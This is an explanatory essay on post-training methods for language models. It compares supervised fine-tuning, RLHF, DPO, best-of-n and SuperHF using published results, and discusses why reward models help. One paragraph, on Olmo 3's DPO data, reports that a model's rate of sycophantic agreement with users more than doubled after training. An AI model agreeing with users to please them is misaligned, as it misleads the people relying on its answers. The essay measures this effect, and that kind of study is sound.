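OpenAI ran a fairer test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The same trained labellers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons for passages from books, and the researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the two. With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, RLHF did about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than SFT on 20,000 demonstrations.

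Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. If a comparison takes one unit of time and a demonstration takes three, the better result took 40,000 units and the worse one 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for comparisons than the Reddit study, although it covers only one task and one model size. The quality advantage appeared only once the researchers had a fairly large set of demonstrations and adding more brought diminishing returns. They didn't test a small set of exceptionally good demonstrations, an approach made well known by LIMA, a 2023 study.

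### What users asked InstructGPT to do

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the original GPT-3 and with a version trained by SFT on their contractors' demonstrations. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions. Many of the tasks in these collections have exact answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

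The researchers used about a million examples from each collection. They kept the versions that their reward model scored highest, which should have favoured FLAN and T0. Labellers then compared each model's responses with those of the SFT model. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | How often labellers preferred it to the SFT model |
| --- | --- | --- |
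| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then RLHF | 73.4% |
| SFT | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | 50% by definition |
| GPT-3 on FLAN | About 1 million public examples | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 on T0 | About 1 million public examples | 26.8% |

In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. They preferred it to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

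Ouyang and colleagues attribute the poor results of FLAN and T0 partly to the tasks these datasets contain. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, translation. The researchers' contractors sorted customers' prompts by type and found a very different mix of tasks.

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Generating text | 45.6% |
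| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests, while generating text and brainstorming made up about 57%, so a million examples of mostly exact-answer tasks were poor preparation. The second explanation is that the inputs in public datasets aren't varied enough.

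The three lower rows in the table are all SFT models, so the comparison with FLAN and T0 can't show whether SFT can handle open-ended tasks. Training on contractors' demonstrations for 13,000 suitable prompts worked much better than training on a million public examples. Only InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model is evidence about the value of preferences, and this comparison has the same flaw as the Reddit study. InstructGPT learned from the demonstrations and from rankings on another 33,000 prompts, but the SFT model got no extra demonstrations to compensate.

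Labellers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This makes it less likely that InstructGPT had only learned the particular preferences of the labellers who trained it.

The 18% is also probably too low for businesses. The prompts came from an interactive web page where customers tried out the models. OpenAI left out requests from products already in use, so an accounts department that classified thousands of invoices a day through its own software would not have appeared in the data.

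### What RLHF did to exact answers

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks with reference answers. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows InstructGPT, the version trained with pretraining text mixed into RLHF.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
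| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| SST, positive or negative sentiment (accuracy) | 89.8% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

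(BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.)

SFT on the contractors' demonstrations also lowered the first four scores, and on DROP the SFT model did almost as badly as the RLHF model. Format may explain some of these losses. F1 here measures the overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. When the prompt included a few examples, which show the expected format, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. The RLHF model still scored only 27.8, and on SQuAD it was 18 points behind GPT-3, so format doesn't seem to explain all the damage from RLHF.

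Sentiment classification is the exception. GPT-3 was already right about 90% of the time, and neither SFT nor RLHF changed that much. These results support the common argument because the preference training that improved open-ended replies did little for this simple task and made several other tasks with reference answers worse.

The remedy was to keep some pretraining going. After each batch of RLHF, the researchers also updated the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight pretraining examples for every scored response. This adds a term to the objective:

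γ × average log p(pretraining text)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gave the added pretraining text a weight γ of 27.8. This text recovered most of the performance lost on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while the labellers' preferences hardly changed. Performance on DROP recovered much less, except when the prompt included examples.

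Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to keep it close to its starting point. Even at 100 times the usual weight, the penalty didn't restore the benchmark scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which include few passages like those in SQuAD or DROP.

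## Can good demonstrations replace human comparisons?

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained by SFT alone, but the SFT model learned from demonstrations written by ordinary contractors and got no extra ones to make up for the lack of rankings. Perhaps it only needed better demonstrations. If so, SFT would be enough for open-ended tasks too, and developers could skip human comparisons.

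### A thousand careful examples

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in a consistent, helpful tone.

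Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models, with ties allowed. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, in the versions available in April 2023. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model.

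Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Learning a style doesn't take many examples. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the responses, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

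LIMA shows that SFT on a small dataset can produce a good assistant, but human comparisons might still have improved it. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 still won 57% of the time. More importantly, the rival models differed from LIMA in their base models as well as their fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of preference training would have required comparing LIMA with a version of LIMA that had preference training on top, which the researchers didn't build. The test was also fairly close to the training data, since colleagues of the people who wrote the training examples wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the two groups had been in contact.

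### Imitating ChatGPT

Crowd workers may also miss a fluent model's errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short reference answers. They also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered.

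| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on the varied conversations made the models worse at answering factual questions but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83%. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

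These results agree with LIMA's claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style, but they also give us reason to trust LIMA's ratings less, because both studies had crowd workers judge fluent text. The results fit the common argument quite well too, because SFT on the narrow dataset closed more than a third of the 7-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT on an exact-answer task without any comparisons.

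The finding that imitation leaves abilities unchanged has held up less well. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions later greatly raised small models' scores in competition mathematics. The results probably differ because R1's solutions contain the intermediate steps, whereas most of ChatGPT's replies gave the student model little to copy except the wording.

### What preference training adds

Some developers publish scores after every stage of training, so readers can see what preference training changes. The table shows scores just before and just after DPO for three families of open models: Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues), Olmo 3 Think (*Olmo 3*, 2025), and a Swiss family described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). AlpacaEval measures the quality of chat responses, and MATH tests exact-answer problems. The AlpacaEval scores come from different set-ups, so only the changes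 within a row are comparable.

| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 42.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 63.4 | 59.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 20.6 | 32.7 | 39.7 | 44.6 |
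| Apertus 1.5 70B | 25.9 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 52.8 |

Every model improved at chat, by 7 to 34 points. In mathematics, four models improved by 5 to 11 points, one hardly changed and two got slightly worse. Preference training also did little for factual recall in Tülu 3. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 8B model's score stayed at 29.3 and the 70B model's fell from 48.6 to 46.3.

The gains in mathematics count against the claim that exact-answer tasks don't need preferences, but they have two possible explanations that don't depend on anyone's taste. The pairs may have contained information about correctness. Tülu 3's preference data included tens of thousands of maths prompts, and a judge who prefers the right solution to the wrong one is checking correctness. Length may also have helped. Xu and colleagues report that the 70B Apertus model's average chat response grew from 253 to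 495 tokens after the first round of DPO, and a model that writes longer answers has more room to work through a calculation. At 405B, DPO lowered Tülu 3's MATH score, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner separation. It describes Amazon's eight-stage recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. The last stage, reinforcement learning against a reward model, followed all the training on reasoning, coding and tool use, and used only conversational prompts. It raised scores on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, by 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage, two sets of competition problems and a test of following exact instructions, changed by at most 1.3 points.

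Gains on chat benchmarks can overstate how much a model has improved for users. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert compares Tülu 3 70B's answers to the same question before and after DPO. The answer after DPO contains similar information but is longer and has more headings and lists. Lambert argues that style is part of what makes writing useful, but also that many models with impressive automatic chat scores did much worse on Arena, where users vote on anonymous responses.

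Further RLVR can also erase the chat gains. When the Olmo team continued RLVR on the 32B model from 750 steps to 2,300, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as after SFT.

None of these pipelines trained an SFT model on an equal amount of additional high-quality demonstrations. The stage scores therefore show that preference training helps after the SFT these teams did, but they don't rule out that some set of demonstrations could have done the same.

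### Keeping the preferences without the reinforcement learning

A developer can use preference data without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is best-of-n fine-tuning, in which the model generates n responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and SFT trains the model to reproduce it. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model in place of a correctness check.

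In the earlier example, 60% of a model's letters to customers were good and 40% were mediocre. If the reward model always ranks a good letter above a mediocre one, the best of four letters is good with probability

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

SFT on the selected letters trains the model towards 97% good letters, slightly more than the 92% that RLHF reached with a KL penalty of weight 0.5. If the developer picks one of the four letters at random, the share stays at 60%. Both cases use the same loss, so all of the improvement comes from the reward model's choice.

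Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, turned this into a direct test of which part of RLHF matters. They kept the reward model and replaced PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, with a supervised loss. In each round, the current model writes a batch of responses, the reward model selects the best, and the model trains on it before writing the next batch. For a prompt x, the loss is

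loss = −log p(best response | x) + β × KL(original model ‖ trained model)

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second resembles RLHF's penalty, but averages over the original model's responses, so it grows when the trained model stops giving responses that the original often gave. Without this second term, models trained with SuperHF got their highest rewards by writing nearly the same response to every prompt.

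All the models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored them on 1,000 new prompts, using a second reward model trained on different prompts from the first. Both SuperHF and PPO raised the score of a model that had already been through SFT, and SuperHF raised it more. SuperHF also raised the score of the base model, but PPO didn't significantly change it.

SuperHF was also much easier to tune. In a search of 100 runs with different settings, the loss grew out of control in 37% of the PPO runs and in none of the SuperHF runs. Reward increased in 85% of SuperHF runs and 15% of PPO runs. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable. SuperHF took roughly six times as long to train because it samples many responses for each one it uses.

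This is good evidence that the reward model matters more than PPO, at least for small models and for a team that found PPO hard to get working. It is weaker evidence that the resulting model was better to use. With GPT-4 as the judge, SuperHF had the highest overall rating of eight models, but it lost head to head against a model trained by plain SFT on the preferred response from each of 49,516 comparisons. The SFT model lost to Alpaca, which was trained on GPT-3.5's responses, and Alpaca lost to SuperHF. A model trained on about 12,000 demonstrations, with no preference data, was also competitive.

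DPO sits between these methods and RLHF.

| Method | Source of the responses | Use of preferences | Learns from the worse response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on preferred responses | Fixed dataset | Choosing the target | No |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | The model, usually sampled once | Choosing the target | No |
| SuperHF | The model, sampled again each round | Choosing the target | No |
| DPO | Usually a fixed dataset | Ranking each pair | Yes |
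| RLHF with PPO | The model, sampled again each round | Scoring every response | Yes |

Sampling again each round is what many people mean by reinforcement learning, so SuperHF removes less of it than its supervised loss suggests. (Developers can also run DPO on fresh samples, as the Apertus team did.)

Pairing a response with a worse one can provide information that no single demonstration contains. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), preference training can improve a model even when the preferred response in each pair is weak. For example, SFT on weak letters teaches a model to write weak letters, but if each letter is paired with a worse one, the model can learn how to improve from the difference between them.

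Olmo 3 uses this idea for part of its DPO data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. Nobody had to judge these pairs, because the team assumed that the larger model's response was better. GPT-4.1 judged the responses for another part of the data. Relying on this assumption about model size may increase sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users to please them. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and it was higher after training only on the unjudged pairs than after training only on the GPT-judged ones.

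### Whose preferences does the student learn?

Demonstrations can contain human preferences without any visible comparisons. For the Stack Exchange portion of LIMA, for example, Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from users' up and down votes. They found that responses improved while the SFT loss on held-out text got worse, so they chose the final version of the model by hand. The users' votes and the researchers' own judgement partly took the place of the reward model used in RLHF.

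The effect is stronger when a preference-trained model writes the demonstrations. If a teacher model writes good letters 92% of the time after RLHF, SFT on its letters can bring a student to 92% with no new comparisons. But the teacher would have stayed at 60% without the comparisons used to train its reward model. If that reward model overrated mediocre letters, the student learns from mediocre letters too.

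Gudibande and colleagues observed this kind of inheritance directly. As they trained their models on more of ChatGPT's responses, the models wrote less toxic text and declined questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had put considerable effort into that behaviour, and the models learned it from the text alone. The researchers conclude that imitation is a good way to avoid paying for fine-tuning data if the base model is strong.

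The chain from human judgements to a model can be long. Chang and colleagues hired nobody to write or label data for Rufus-Air. Their nine million SFT examples came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses by DeepSeek-R1 and other post-trained models. R1 was trained partly on DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Rufus-Air's final stage used another organisation's open reward model. Any human judgements may have entered several models earlier in the chain, where the Rufus-Air team can't inspect or change them.

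SFT on an existing assistant's letters is a sensible shortcut for an accounts department that likes how the assistant writes to customers. It becomes a problem when the department's preferences differ from those the assistant learned. If the assistant was rewarded for long, friendly replies with bullet points, a model trained on its letters will write that way too. To get the short, formal letters it wants, the department will have to rewrite the assistant's letters or choose among them.

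### Feedback on the student's own writing

Unlike copying a teacher's text, on-policy distillation gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The teacher's feedback is the probability it would have given each token of the student's response.

Xu and colleagues used a version of this, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), to bring the 8B Apertus model closer to a published charter of principles. The model first responds to a prompt. A judge, which is another language model, reads the response alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The researchers then add the advice to the prompt and calculate the probabilities that the same model would now give to each token of its original response. The model with the advice acts as teacher to the model without it. For a prompt x, advice a and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise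 is roughly

sum over t of KL(p(next token | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(next token | x, a, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the student opens a reminder with "You must" and the judge calls this too harsh, that advice makes "You" a less probable first word and "Please" a more probable one. Training moves the student towards these probabilities until it writes as though it had received the advice. RLHF would give the whole reminder one score, while this method shows which words to change.

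The short stage ran for 117 updates on 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 chips. The model's score for following the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 32.7 to 42.7, but its MATH score fell from 44.6 to 41.4. In a trial on the 70B model, after the researchers had fixed a configuration error, the charter score rose by only 2.4 points.

SDPO uses neither a reward nor a comparison, so it challenges the need for preference data more strongly than ordinary distillation does. But it still depends on judgement, since people wrote down what they wanted in the charter and the judge had to be able to apply it to a particular reply. The Apertus team also ran this stage after DPO, so the result doesn't show how well a charter would work on a model with no earlier preference training.

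SFT can therefore replace the reinforcement learning step more easily than it can replace the preference data. SuperHF and best-of-n fine-tuning work without PPO, but they still need a reward model to select outputs. LIMA is the best counterexample, but even there people chose many of the demonstrations by vote. A department that wants better letters than its clerks usually write can train a model on the better ones with plain SFT, but a person, or a model that has learned from people, still has to decide which letters are better.

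## Does it matter more that checking is easier than writing?

Once people have judged which of the department's letters are better, DPO can train the model directly on those judgements, while RLHF first uses them to train a reward model. RLHF usually produces a better model, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They conclude that reinforcement learning helps when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. That can be true whether a task has one right answer or many, so their account divides tasks differently from the common argument.

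### Why a reward model shouldn't help

A comparison carries at most one bit, so 1,000 comparisons of letters carry at most 1,000 bits about what readers like. A reward model trained on them can't contain more than that, apart from what was already in its base model, and DPO can start from the same base model. Having the reward model score a million new letters adds no information about what readers like, because no person has looked at those letters. Processing data can't add information about its source (a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality), so training a reward model first can only lose information, and DPO ought to do at least as well.

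It usually doesn't. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online methods, which train on fresh samples from the model, with offline methods such as ordinary DPO, which use a fixed dataset. Offline training improved when the responses in the dataset resembled what the starting model would write, but it still generally did worse than online training.

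Swamy and colleagues make the puzzle more precise with a theorem. A language model can serve as a judge, because the log-probability it gives a response works as a score. If the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same set of scores, and every training step finds the best possible solution, then training through the reward model produces the same language model as training directly on the comparisons, however many comparisons there are. The basic version of the theorem replaces RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. A version with the penalty also assumes that the language model can represent the ideal solution exactly.

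A case with two possible replies shows why. Say that labellers preferred reply A to reply B in 80 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this best with a score difference of ln 4, or 1.39. Reinforcement learning with the variety bonus (at a weight of 1) makes each reply's probability proportional to e^reward, so A becomes four times as likely as B and the model writes it 80% of the time. Direct training skips the scores and looks for the probabilities at which

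p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 0.8

This gives 80% again.

### Better summaries from the same comparisons

To see where the theorem fails, the researchers matched its conditions as closely as they could. They fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on 117,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. They then added one layer to the resulting SFT model to output a score, and trained this reward model on the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons they used for offline DPO.

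The researchers used the DPO loss again for the online route, so the loss couldn't explain any difference. The model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
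| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of updates and no new human judgements. Online DPO also improved models that had already been through offline DPO on the same comparisons. The procedure was only loosely online, since the model wrote all its samples in one batch before training and didn't refresh them as it changed.

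The researchers considered five other explanations before settling on their own. The reward model labels fresh samples using only what it learned from the old comparisons, which counts against the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Both routes used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, so online training's advantage probably doesn't come from staying closer to it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which suggests that more samples don't make optimisation much easier.

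A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. However, online DPO still raised the offline model from 56.8% to 65.2% on a narrow dataset made only of the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o picking the winners.

Testing did not rule out the fifth explanation, that reward models handle unfamiliar responses better. Swamy and colleagues object that it doesn't explain the main finding, that the reward model was also the better judge of familiar responses. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, its likelihood was 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the smaller DPO model used as a judge. Both models started from the same network and were trained on the same data.

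### A simple judge needs less data

Their own hypothesis is that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. Suppose readers like letters that name the right amount and stay under 100 words. A judge only needs to find the amount and count the words, while a writer has to plan ahead and choose every word so that the finished letter passes both tests.

The mathematics of the ideal RLHF model makes this precise. If the model has written part of a response, its score for a possible next token is

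score(token) = log of the sum of e^reward over all responses that continue from that token

A reward model scores a finished letter, while the model that writes the letter has to score each possible next token. Its score for opening with "Dear" depends on every letter that could begin that way. DPO fits these token-by-token scores directly from the comparisons, so it has to learn a more complicated function than a reward model does.

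Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for either. The reward model therefore becomes a fairly simple judge, and reinforcement learning trains a writer to do well by that judge. Together, these steps limit the search to writers that are ideal for some simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all writers. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result as RLHF if someone could restrict it to those writers, but they know of no convenient way to do that except RLHF. On this account, RLHF works better without extra information because it assumes, correctly, that the standard behind the comparisons is simple.

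There is some evidence that checking summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Using a larger model to write the summaries did improve the results.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, put a number on the saving in a simplified setting where responses are two tokens long. Suppose a response has d measurable features and readers care about only k of them. With n comparisons, the errors in the learned rewards shrink roughly as

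reward model: k × log(d) / n

DPO: d / n

With 1,000 features of which five matter, k × log(d) is about 35, so DPO needs roughly 29 times as many comparisons as reward modeling to reach the same error, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from having so few relevant features because each token's score combines the reward with the starting model's probabilities, and that combination can depend on all 1,000 features. The reward-model figure assumes an ideal learner that can search every small set of features. A method fast enough to run in practice has a weaker guarantee.

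Under the same theory, DPO does better than RLHF when the language model can express what people want but the reward model can't, because going through the reward model loses part of what they want. Shi and colleagues produced both outcomes with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true standard. RLHF did better when they gave it that standard as its reward and froze half of the language model's layers, while DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the language model unfrozen.

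### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first asked for two-word summaries. For a single-token response, the sum in the formula above has only one term, so the writer's score and the judge's score are equal. A two-word summary is close to that case. Because no human comparisons of such summaries existed, GPT-4o wrote pairs of them, chose the better one in each pair, wrote the references for the test and judged the results. The SFT model won 6.3% of the time, offline DPO 21.9%, and online DPO after offline DPO 23.2%.

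Online training added 9.6 points in the equivalent comparison of full-length summaries and 1.3 points here. Those figures aren't quite on the same scale, since the opponent changed from a Reddit poster to GPT-4o. But the advantage did shrink a lot, from 19% of the offline score to 6%.

The second test made the judge more complicated by replacing human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that the model never sees. If the reference is "customer disputes the late fee" and the model writes "customer refuses late fee", three words match, and the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

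This test resembles an exact-answer task. To score a summary by ROUGE-L, a judge has to know the reference, and a judge that knows the reference could write it out. Similarly, if the question is "How many invoices are overdue?" and there is no answer key, the only sure way to check the answer "7" is to count the invoices. An answer key would itself be a label. So a judge learned from comparisons adds nothing here, as the common argument claims.

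The resemblance is imperfect because a Reddit post doesn't determine the wording of one person's summary the way the ledger determines the number of overdue invoices. Both methods may have scored alike because there was little more for either to learn. Shi and colleagues suggest instead that a model with 1.4 billion parameters can't represent the ideal writer for this reward, which would prevent online DPO from doing much better than offline DPO. The ROUGE-L results include no score for the SFT model, so they don't show whether preference training helped.

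Varying the size of the dataset gives a further test, because with unlimited comparisons DPO would eventually find the right writer and the gap should close. In the preprint, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points (wider than in the table above) as the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data. They take this to mean that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset holds. That may be so, but the hypothesis is compatible with both a constant gap and a shrinking one, so neither result would support it much.

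### What the SFT model had learned from

The two-word experiment tests how best to use comparisons, since offline and online DPO both use them. It doesn't test whether to collect comparisons in the first place, so it doesn't show that SFT is enough when judging is no easier than writing. Taken at face value, the SFT score even suggests the opposite, because preference data raised it from 6.3% to 21.9%.

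That jump is probably misleading too, because much of it may just come from the model learning the format. The appendix describes a single SFT dataset, the 117,000 ordinary Reddit summaries, and mentions no two-word demonstrations. For the two-word task, the researchers changed the end of the prompt from "TL;DR:" to "Two-Word TL;DR:" and cut the output off after five tokens. The SFT model had apparently never been trained on two-word summaries, and many of its answers were presumably the first few words of a normal one, such as "My landlord wants to keep". The DPO model had been trained on a pair of two-word summaries for every training post.

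SFT on the better summary in each of GPT-4o's pairs would have shown whether preferences add anything to good demonstrations. The two-word task can't show this without that comparison.

The full-length results have the same imbalance as OpenAI's original study of these posts, because the SFT model got no extra demonstrations to match the comparisons. The smaller SFT model also hadn't reached the limit set by its demonstrations. It won only 26.2% of its comparisons with the posters, while a model that imitated them perfectly would win about half.

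But the idea behind the hypothesis does extend to SFT. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a model that learns only from correct answers, where any correct answer will do. Suppose a customer's question has three acceptable replies. A clerk might always use the first, alternate between the first and third, or use all three. If the clerk uses one or more of the replies, each equally often, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible habits. Over ten such questions, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations of habits, all of which give only acceptable replies.

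A single judge that accepts the right three replies to each question accepts the replies of all these clerks. SFT trains the model to reproduce the particular clerk's habits, which is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues prove that such training can fail to learn even when there are few possible judges. They also give an algorithm that does learn, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of possible judges.

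If each question has one right answer, the count is 2¹ − 1 = 1 for each, and the problem disappears because imitating the clerk is the same as being correct. This gives the common argument better support than it usually gets, since it explains why the number of right answers should matter to SFT. But the remedy for tasks with many right answers is a different way of learning from demonstrations, which doesn't involve human preferences.

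### Does DPO have to learn to write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to the simple-judge hypothesis in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that a DPO-trained model is usually a worse judge than a reward model trained on the same comparisons, but they dispute that this is because the DPO-trained model has to learn to write as well as to judge.

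A DPO model can provably score every right answer above every wrong one while barely improving at writing right answers. If the gap in scores is always at least δ, the model's chance of writing a right answer need not have grown by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ equal to β, a model that started with one chance in a billion could score every right answer above every wrong one and still have fewer than three chances in a billion of writing a right answer.

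They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. A correct route can be very hard to find but is easy to check. After training on pairs of a correct and an incorrect route, a 1-billion-parameter DPO model picked the correct one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the reward model. The DPO model produced no correct routes when asked to write them itself.

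Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each method handles wording. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one phrasing can raise a paraphrase's score less, or even lower it. A reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for phrasings with the same meaning. The researchers trained both kinds of judge to prefer a few sentences that express agreement to a few that express disagreement. Both were perfect on those sentences, but on paraphrases the reward model stayed perfect while the DPO model was right about 2% of the time. With ordinary chat data, DPO judges also tended to do worse than reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

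This is good evidence against one step in Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since judging well clearly didn't require learning to write. It doesn't contradict their central result. The Hamiltonian experiment is an extreme case of a model that has learned to judge from comparisons but can't yet write. Further training against a judge ought to help such a model, if it ever produces a correct route for the judge to reward.

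The two explanations predict different results for short answers. If the reward model's advantage comes from recognising unfamiliar wording, it could persist even when a response is one token long, because the model can recognise a synonym that never appeared in training. If the advantage comes from checking being simpler than writing, it should disappear. The two-word experiment supports the simplicity explanation, but only mildly, because a dataset of that size probably left few common words unseen. Both effects could well be present in full-length summaries.

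### A Sudoku, a sentiment label and an essay

The common argument and the simple-judge account are about different questions. The number of right answers helps determine whether a developer needs human preferences, while how simple judging is compared with writing helps determine whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort.

| Task | One right answer? | Is judging simpler than writing? | Human preferences needed? | Should reinforcement learning help? |
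| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment label | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the model sometimes succeeds |
| Two-word summary | No | Hardly | Probably, or demonstrations chosen by someone with taste | Little |
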